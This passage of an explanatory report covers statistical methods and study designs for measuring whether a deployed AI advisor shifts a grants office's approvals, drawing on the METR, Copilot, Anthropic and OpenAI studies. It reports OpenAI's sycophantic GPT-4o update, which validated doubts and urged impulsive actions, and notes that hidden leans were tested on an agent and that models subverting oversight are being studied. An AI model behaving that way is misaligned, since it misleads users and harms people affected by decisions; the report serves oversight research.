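The office concludes that the advisor has an effect if Λ ever reaches 20. Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets repeatedly against the claim that the advisor has no effect. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler's money stays at €1 on average, so the chance of ever holding €20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. That limit holds however often the office checks Λ.

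The protection makes the test less sensitive. With τ set at 3 points and two months of evenly split applications, the always-valid test needs a difference of 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary test. The next table compares how long the office would have to randomize applications for an 80% chance of detecting a steady effect.

| True effect on approvals | One planned test | Always-valid test, checked monthly |
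|---|---|---|
| −5 points | Under 3 weeks | 2 months |
| −3 points | Under 2 months | About 4 months |
| −2 points | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| −1 point | 15 months | Over 2½ years |

A small lean can therefore go undetected for a long time, even in an office that decides 5,000 applications a month. A lean of 1 percentage point against approval would still mean 600 fewer approvals a year there.

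The always-valid test looks slow here because the planned test assumes the office already knows the size of the effect. If the office plans for a 1-point effect and the true one is 5 points, it will wait 15 months to detect an effect that the always-valid test would probably have found in two. Johari and colleagues compared the two approaches on over 40,000 past website experiments. The always-valid test sometimes needed two to three times as much data as a planned test based on the correct effect, but it typically needed much less when the planned effect was wrong by 30% or 50%.

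Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) extend always-valid tests to surveys in which each person makes several choices, in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*. They simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every 10 people, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test raised a false alarm in about 35% of surveys and the always-valid test in under 5%. Their method needs new people to keep joining, so it does not suit a fixed group of 120 caseworkers.

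An office that stops at the first alarm can also miss accumulating influence. If it stops after detecting an immediate effect of −2 points, it won't see the effect grow to −5. Molitor and colleagues describe a rule for stopping only once the estimate is precise enough as well as significant. The grants office should also set a minimum duration, such as a year, and stop earlier only if it finds serious harm.

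### Watching for a sudden change

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed to notice when a stable rate changes, for example after a supplier updates the advisor. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* uses it to follow hospitals' quality indicators. In the version described in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, the office first chooses the normal rate, say 40%, and the rate it wants to detect, say 35%. Each application then changes a running score:

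- A refusal adds ln(0.65 / 0.60) ≈ 0.080.
- An approval subtracts ln(0.40 / 0.35) ≈ 0.134.
- If the score would fall below zero, it stays at zero.

While caseworkers approve 40% of applications, the score keeps falling back to zero. If they start approving 35%, it climbs by about 0.005 per application on average. With an alarm limit of 7, the chart would detect the fall after about 1,100 applications, or a week, and raise a false alarm roughly once every three years. With a limit of 5, it would detect the fall two or three days sooner but raise a false alarm about every five months. A fall to 39% would take around six months to detect with a limit of 7.

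The chart is fast because it treats the 40% as known and needs no comparison group. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the advisor's influence from weaker applications or a tighter budget. An analyst can partly correct for this by replacing the 40% with a prediction for each application, based on records from before the advisor. Even with these predictions, the number of false alarms depends on the mix of cases. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients had a considerable effect. An alarm should therefore prompt the office to investigate, using a holdout group to show whether the advisor is responsible.

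### Testing many outcomes

The office will probably want to test more than the overall approval rate, perhaps 20 outcomes such as approvals by region, type of applicant and size of grant. If the advisor affects none of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% here. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but the office then needs 1.9 times as much data for the same power. With 60 caseworkers in each group and no baseline data, the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.7 to 5.1 points.

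The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *j*-th with 0.05 × j/20, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. Their thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure accepts three results, while Bonferroni accepts only the smallest.

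Johari and colleagues show that Bonferroni still works if the office monitors all 20 outcomes with always-valid tests and stops whenever it likes. The usual form of Benjamini–Hochberg can fail under some stopping rules. A stricter form is safe, but with 20 outcomes it divides every threshold by a further 3.6, and none of the results in this example would pass. Choosing one main outcome in advance and treating the others as leads for later studies needs less data.

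### Counting the cost

The largest cost of a holdout is usually the lost benefit of the advisor. Suppose the advisor saves caseworkers five minutes per application, each caseworker handles 500 applications a year, and their time costs €40 an hour. A year-long holdout of 60 caseworkers then loses 2,500 hours, worth €100,000. A holdout of 12 loses 500 hours, worth €20,000. The smaller holdout costs a fifth as much and yields a little over a third of the information, so it is good value if baseline data make the estimate precise enough.

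A holdout also affects the quality of decisions. If the advisor reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points, 60 caseworkers in a holdout will make 600 more wrong decisions in a year than they would have made with the advisor. If the advisor raises the error rate by 2 points, they will make 600 fewer. The office does not know before the experiment which is true.

Running two procedures at once also takes work, because trainers have to maintain instructions for both and managers have to cover absences without mixing the groups. Silent recommendations for the holdout's 30,000 applications would cost €3,000 at ten cents each. If two senior caseworkers each spend half an hour per file on 1,000 files, a quality check would take 1,000 hours and cost €40,000 at the same hourly rate.

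These sums are small compared with the money the decisions control, though they look large next to the price of the software. If the average grant is €18,000, a fall of 3,000 approvals a year affects €54 million.

### When people refuse to work without AI

An experiment can also become impossible because people are no longer willing to work without AI. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported this problem in February (METR, 2026). Its first study, in early 2025, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task.

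By then many developers relied on coding agents, and more of them refused to take part. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

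In this study, METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first study, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the study was missing the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most.

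For example, suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 50 tasks and by 40% on another 50, for an average saving of 25%. If developers hold back 25 of the tasks with the larger saving, the average among the remaining tasks is (50 × 10 + 25 × 40) / 75 = 20%. Perfectly randomizing the remaining tasks would not correct this 5-point underestimate.

The data give some support to METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI cut the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast. A rough allowance for missing tasks and developers raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%, but TFD deliberately leaned towards high figures in the allowance, so the 20% is more an illustration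 than an estimate.

METR proposed six other ways to study the question:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to follow the rules.
- Randomizing developers instead of tasks would leave less room for choosing tasks, but more developers might refuse to join and the estimate would be less precise.
- Giving everyone fixed tasks would prevent people from holding any back, although the tasks might differ from their usual work.
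- Records of ordinary work, such as code and conversations with AI, involve no withholding but bring back confounding.
- Questionnaires combined with studies of how people spend their time could help, despite the weaknesses of self-reports.
- Tests of what AI agents can do alone would provide related evidence, but they do not measure an agent's effect on a person.

A later METR note, Kwa (2026), shows how heavily estimates based on work records depend on assumptions. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

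The grants office is in a better position because applicants, not caseworkers, decide which applications arrive. The computer can therefore randomize all of them, and nobody can keep the most suitable ones out of the study. Caseworkers could still resign, postpone files or turn to a personal chatbot. They are more likely to do these things once they depend on the advisor, so the office should form its holdout group before anyone starts using it.

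### When withholding is defensible

Withholding the advisor is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it improves decisions. Applicants in the holdout group then get the same service everyone got before, which may turn out to be better. Staff enthusiasm doesn't prove that the advisor helps, because people can like an advisor that makes their decisions worse. Withholding is also easier to defend when supply is limited. If trainers can prepare only 60 caseworkers this year, choosing them at random is at least as fair as letting managers choose.

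The size of the holdout is also an ethical matter. Hemming and Taljaard argue that it is unethical to expose people to research risks unnecessarily, either because a study enrolls more participants than it needs or because bias makes its results uninformative. A holdout too small to detect any plausible effect is also hard to justify, since some applicants bear the risk and nobody learns much. The office should therefore use baseline data to shrink the holdout before it accepts a weaker test.

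The case for withholding advice weakens as evidence grows that the advice helps. If the advisor reliably catches an error that could deprive a family of emergency money, the office should give everyone that warning and randomize only the rest of the advice. The CONSORT guideline recommends that researchers set the rules for interim checks in advance, ideally with an independent committee to monitor the data, because exceptionally good results may require them to stop early. The grants office could ask such a committee to end the holdout if the advisor clearly reduces errors and to withdraw the advisor if it clearly increases them.

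Applicants have more at stake than caseworkers but usually no say in the experiment. Hemming and Taljaard warn that randomizing whole groups is not a way to avoid asking individuals for consent. Where individual consent is impractical, the office should at least have an ethics review, tell applicants that the study exists and let them appeal to someone outside it.

If withholding the advice is unacceptable, the office can vary it or use before-and-after data, though neither measures the same thing as a holdout. The table compares the designs for 120 caseworkers and 60,000 applications a year. The detectable effects for caseworkers assume ρ = 0.02.

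| Design | Main cost | Time | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized applications | Half of applications go without advice | Under 2 months to detect 3 points | Effect of advice on people who see it half the time |
| Holdout of 60 caseworkers | 30,000 applications without the advisor | A year to detect 3.7 points, or 2.5 with baseline data | Global effect |
| Holdout of 12 caseworkers | 6,000 applications without the advisor | A year to detect 6.2 points, or 4.2 with baseline data | Global effect |
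| Holdout of 6 local offices | 30,000 applications without the advisor | A year to detect about 7 points | Global effect, including influence between colleagues |
| Staggered rollout | Some offices wait up to a year | A year, with at least one group still waiting | Global effect at each length of use |
| Stepped double wedge | Repeated switching and retraining | A year, but imprecise with 120 people | Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects |
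| Randomly varied advice | Consent and testing of prompts | About a month to detect 8 points on borderline applications | Effect of the advice's direction |
| Logged alternatives | Extra model runs and labelling | Depends on how often the advice varies | Effect of one feature of the advice |
| Before-and-after data | Mainly an analyst's time | Two years of old records and one year with the advisor | Global effect, if nothing else changed |

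## How an AI lab could measure its deployed assistant

An organization that studies its own decisions is limited by its own size. The lab that built the advisor could study hundreds of organizations at once, because it controls which version each customer gets and when. But a lab normally does not see what its customers decide.

### What the lab and the customer can each see

| Information | Lab | Customer |
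|---|---|---|
| Model version and hidden instructions | Yes | Often not |
| Conversations | Yes, within the limits of its contracts | Only if it stores them |
| Final decisions | Only if users mention them | Yes |
| Later outcomes | No | Sometimes |
| Decisions made without the assistant | No | Yes |
| Use by other customers | Yes | No |

Suppose the lab updates the grants office's advisor in June. The lab can see that the advisor now recommends refusal on 65% of applications instead of 60%, but not whether caseworkers follow it. The office can see that approvals have fallen from 38% to 35%, but it may not know about the update and may blame weaker applications. If they combined their records, they could identify the update as a plausible cause, but they still could not measure its influence because they would have no comparable decisions made in June with the old version.

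Some labs and vendors have studied real use of their products. OpenAI's work with Penda Health combined both kinds of record, but most such studies have used only data the company could see.

### Microsoft's trial of Copilot

Microsoft has shown that a vendor can randomize access to an AI assistant across many customers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarizes and drafts text in Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024.

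Copilot was new, and each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Firms that joined the trial agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random and to recruit at least two workers for each of those licences. About half of the workers got Copilot, and the firms were asked to keep the groups separate for six months. The researchers compared workers only with colleagues at the same firm and used at least four months of pre-trial data to improve precision.

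Microsoft's software automatically recorded what workers did in its email, meeting and document programs:

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of access to Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours |
| Working time per week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours |
| Email threads answered per week | 13.6 | No detectable change |
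| Time in online meetings per week | 5.2 hours | No detectable change |
| Time from creating to completing a shared document | 288 hours | −42 hours |

Over 90% of the workers with access tried Copilot, but on average they used it in only 41% of weeks. Dillon and colleagues estimate it saved 3.6 hours of email a week for those who used it in at least half of the weeks. The estimate assumes Copilot saved no time for people who used it less often, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

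Two other firms agreed to take part in the trial but never randomized, five left early, and some workers in the control group got Copilot licences anyway. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the trial provides little evidence about firms where everyone has it.

The trial's main limitation for measuring influence is that the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work. If the grants office had taken part, the trial might have shown that caseworkers spent less time on email, but not that they approved fewer applications. The trial is good evidence that a vendor can randomize who gets access, and a similar trial could measure influence if customers also supplied records of their decisions.

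### Studying conversations without a comparison group

Labs can also look for signs of influence in conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential".

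Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations, so it could not follow a person over time. The conversations rarely showed what people did afterwards. The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as regret over a message Claude had written, in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets following the advice may never return to mention it.

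This method would probably miss a lean in the advisor's recommendations to the grants office. An accurate comment that recommends refusal because of a thin budget would get the lowest rating, even if the advisor made the same choice on thousands of borderline applications.

The study also had no comparison group. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model, because the people giving feedback may have changed or users may have come to trust AI more. If Anthropic had given some randomly chosen users the new models earlier than others, it could have separated the models' effect from these other changes.

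### What OpenAI's A/B tests missed

OpenAI ran a randomized comparison before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, but the comparison used the wrong outcomes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

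Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

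Random assignment can show which version users prefer, but not whether that version gives them better advice. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude's ratings, where users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. OpenAI's update also used ratings in training, adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that probably encouraged the model to agree with people. Testing the updated model with the same kind of rating was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem.

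Two other features of the release could hide an advisor's influence. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so testing them separately was not enough. Short tests also cannot detect habituation, and OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

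OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. Volunteers may notice things that don't show up in ratings, but because they choose to take part, their decisions are a poor guide to how the model will affect everyone else.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal. It combines Microsoft's random assignment across firms with a record of what customers decide. Suppose that the lab behind the grants office's advisor also supplies 199 other funders, and that all 200 agree to take part. (These customers are invented too.)

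1. Before the upgrade, the lab and its customers choose one main outcome. Here it is the approval rate.
2. An outside party randomly assigns 90 customers to upgrade now and 90 to upgrade in three months. The other 20 keep the old version for a year.
3. On a random 5% of applications, the lab also stores a second response from the same version and one from the other version.
4. The customers log every decision, including those that caseworkers make without the advisor.
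5. The outside party analyses the results according to a published plan, and publishes them whatever they are.
6. A rule written before the upgrade determines what happens next.

Comparing the two versions' responses gives an early warning of the upgrade's effects. If both versions make the same recommendation on 94% of applications, the upgrade can reverse the advice on only 6%, though differences in wording could still affect decisions on the rest. With the second response from the same version, the analyst can estimate the effect of particular features, such as a critical opening.

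To see how precise the comparison would be, suppose that customers' approval rates change from one quarter to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points, even without an upgrade. After three months, the analyst compares the changes at the 90 upgraded customers with those at the 110 still on the old version. The standard error is

4 × √(1/90 + 1/110) ≈ 0.57 points,

so the minimum detectable effect is about 1.6 points. Once only 20 customers still have the old version, it rises to at least 2.6 points. The small group can reveal a large delayed effect, but not a subtle one.

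Pooling customers also helps those too small to study alone. A funder with ten caseworkers could give the new version to five of them, but even after a year it could detect only differences of about 13 points or more. In the pooled study, it contributes to a much more precise average. That average may not describe this funder, though, and the funder still wouldn't know how much its own decisions have changed.

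Opposite effects at different customers can also cancel out. Suppose the upgrade raises approvals by 3 points at half of the customers and lowers them by 3 points at the other half. The average effect is zero, but the standard deviation of the changes rises from 4 to √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The study would have about a 60% chance of detecting that increase, so the analyst should compare the spread of the changes as well as their average.

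### A rule for acting on the result

The lab and its customers might agree that a change of up to 2 points in either direction is tolerable. For the grants office, 2 points would mean 1,200 approvals a year. The rule could then depend on the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions:

- If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points, the remaining upgrades can go ahead.
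- If the whole interval lies below −2 or above +2, the lab stops the upgrades, tells every customer and offers the old version back.
- In any other case, the waiting customers keep the old version while experienced caseworkers, who do not know which version was used, review a sample of files.

If the versions have the same effect, the study has an 88% chance of letting the upgrades go ahead. If the new version actually lowers approvals by 5 points, the study will almost certainly stop the upgrades. If it lowers approvals by 3 points, the study has only about a 42% chance of stopping the upgrades, and will otherwise almost always lead to a review.

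A change in the approval rate may be an improvement, so the reviewers should examine files even when the result is clear. If they find that the new version leads to better decisions, the customers can choose it knowing what it changes.

The rule should specify which results stop an upgrade, while leaving the lab free to stop one that passes the test. The expert testers at OpenAI had noticed a problem that did not show up in the measured outcomes, and the company has since committed to blocking releases on such qualitative evidence even when its A/B tests look good.

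### When both versions share a lean

As with varied advice, comparing two versions cannot show the effect of having the advisor at all. Here are three possible situations in the grants office:

| Without the advisor | Old version | New version | Difference between versions | Effect of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 35% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 40% | 35% | 33% | −2 points | −7 points |
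| 40% | 42% | 40% | −2 points | 0 points |

In the top row, both versions have the same lean, so comparing them shows no difference. The difference is −2 points in both of the other rows, although the new version strongly affects approvals in one and has no effect in the other.

The lab therefore needs some customers without the advisor. It could randomly assign start dates to new customers, as long as they log their decisions while they wait. In the earlier example, the advisor lowers approvals by an average of about 2.3 points during its first three months. If the lab gave it to 20 new customers immediately and to 20 others three months later, the lab would miss this effect more often than not. With 60 in each group, the lab would detect the effect almost nine times in ten.

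Long use of the old version can also distort the comparison between versions. Suppose the new version has no lean, but caseworkers have used the old one for a year. They would approve 35% of applications if they kept the old version, but might approve only 39% after the upgrade because it has made them slightly stricter. The first months would show a rise of 4 percentage points, although data from new caseworkers would show that the old version had lowered approvals by 5. Following the upgraded customers for a year would show whether the remaining 1-point gap disappears.

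### Linking the records

The lab and the customer need to match advice to decisions while sharing only the necessary information. The grants office could generate a random code for each application and attach it to every request to the advisor about that application. The lab would send the outside party the code, the version and the direction of the advice. The office would send the code, the decision, its date and an anonymous number for the caseworker. The outside party could then match the two tables without seeing the conversation or the applicant's name.

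The outside party should return only totals, because the lab could otherwise use the codes to connect each decision with the conversation about it. Totals can still reveal something about a person if a group is very small. The matched records may also count as personal data, even without names.

The lab would have to label, within its own systems, whether each piece of advice favoured approval or refusal. The study by Sharma and colleagues shows that a lab can use a model to classify many conversations without researchers reading them. In their checks, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. That standard is lenient, and the proposed study would need the model's labels to match a human's exactly. Random labelling errors would make the advice look less influential than it is.

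Some decisions will remain unmatched because caseworkers may discuss an application through a personal account, or forget the code if they have to enter it by hand. The codes are needed only to analyze individual responses. Versions can be compared without them, because the outside party knows which version each customer was assigned and can count all of that customer's decisions.

### Consent to varied advice

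In the Copilot trial, the firms were responsible for informing workers and obtaining any necessary consent. The proposed study would need more than that, because it affects the grants office, its caseworkers and its applicants. The office can agree to take part as a customer, but it can't consent on behalf of the caseworkers or applicants.

Labs already change their assistants' advice without asking users. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Randomizing when a customer gets an upgrade it would receive anyway adds little risk, and customers who wait may be safer if the new version has a fault. Storing a response that nobody sees adds no risk to the decision, but it adds to the data the lab holds.

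A lab should test assigned leans only on old or invented applications. The Anthropic trial gave its agent hidden leans, but the analysts worked on a fictional farm service. If a lab told the grants office's advisor to argue for refusal on randomly chosen live applications, some applicants would probably lose grants because of the experiment. On live cases, the lab should vary only the advisor's version, or choose at random between responses the advisor would ordinarily give.

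Caseworkers should know that the study exists, but they do not need to know which version they have. The office could tell them that versions may differ between customers, that the lab stores some responses they never see, and that an outside party will analyse their decisions. This notice might make them more sceptical of the advice, so the advisor may have less influence during the study than in ordinary use. The comparison between versions remains fair if every customer gives the same notice.

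### Old versions with known faults

Keeping 20 customers on an old version becomes harder to justify once the lab finds a serious fault in it. The lab should correct security flaws and dangerous errors in both versions as soon as it can. If it can't correct the old version, it should end that part of the study and report the comparison up to that date.

Correcting a faulty model can also change its advice. When OpenAI realised that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it changed the model's hidden instructions on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within a few days, users could have received answers from the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model, and a log that recorded only "GPT-4o" would not distinguish between them.

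Customers assigned to the old version should be free to leave that group, but the analyst should still count them in it, as in any intention-to-treat analysis.

### Commercial incentives

A lab has little commercial reason to look for influence that its customers have not noticed. If it finds that applicants lost thousands of grants because of its advisor, it may lose customers or face legal claims. The grants office may not want to know either, since it made the decisions.

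The Copilot trial shows how commercial interests can affect a study without anyone changing the results. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, which were interested in adopting Copilot early. The main outcomes, such as time spent on email, were ones a buyer might care about. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft. According to Dillon and colleagues, the company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns but left them full discretion over the results. The paper reports several outcomes that did not detectably change, which supports their account.

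Publishing the plan beforehand would make it harder for a lab to replace an inconvenient outcome with a better-looking one. An outside party should also control the random assignment and receive the decisions directly from customers. Otherwise, the lab could stop the study when early results looked bad, and nobody else would have the data.

### Could the embedded assessors do it?

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside assessors more access to their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto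 their reports, but it can require the researchers to remove certain categories of information, including customer data.

This is the closest arrangement to what the protocol needs. METR has also run randomized trials of AI use by software developers. But its agreement covers Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management, and the published terms contain nothing about customers' decisions. Employee-like access would not include records of those decisions if Anthropic's employees do not have them.

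Redactions could also make the results hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. A study of influence might be easier to publish, because the difference in approval rates between two versions of an assistant reveals little about how the lab trained them.

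OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, so neither task involves customers' decisions.

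The other two have similar limits. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. A model could have a strong lean without doing either. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to selected models, internal evaluations, and transcripts from training and evaluation runs. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

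Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Fuller access to OpenAI would help an assessor measure influence, but the assessor would also need data on customers' decisions, control over when each customer upgrades, and about a year to follow the customers.

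The assessors could still prepare by running two released versions, if they had access to them, on the same old applications and measuring how often the recommendations differ. They could also check that a lab followed the random assignment and stored the unseen responses correctly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but its details are not final. Transluce would need agreements with OpenAI's customers as well as with OpenAI to include the influence of a deployed assistant.
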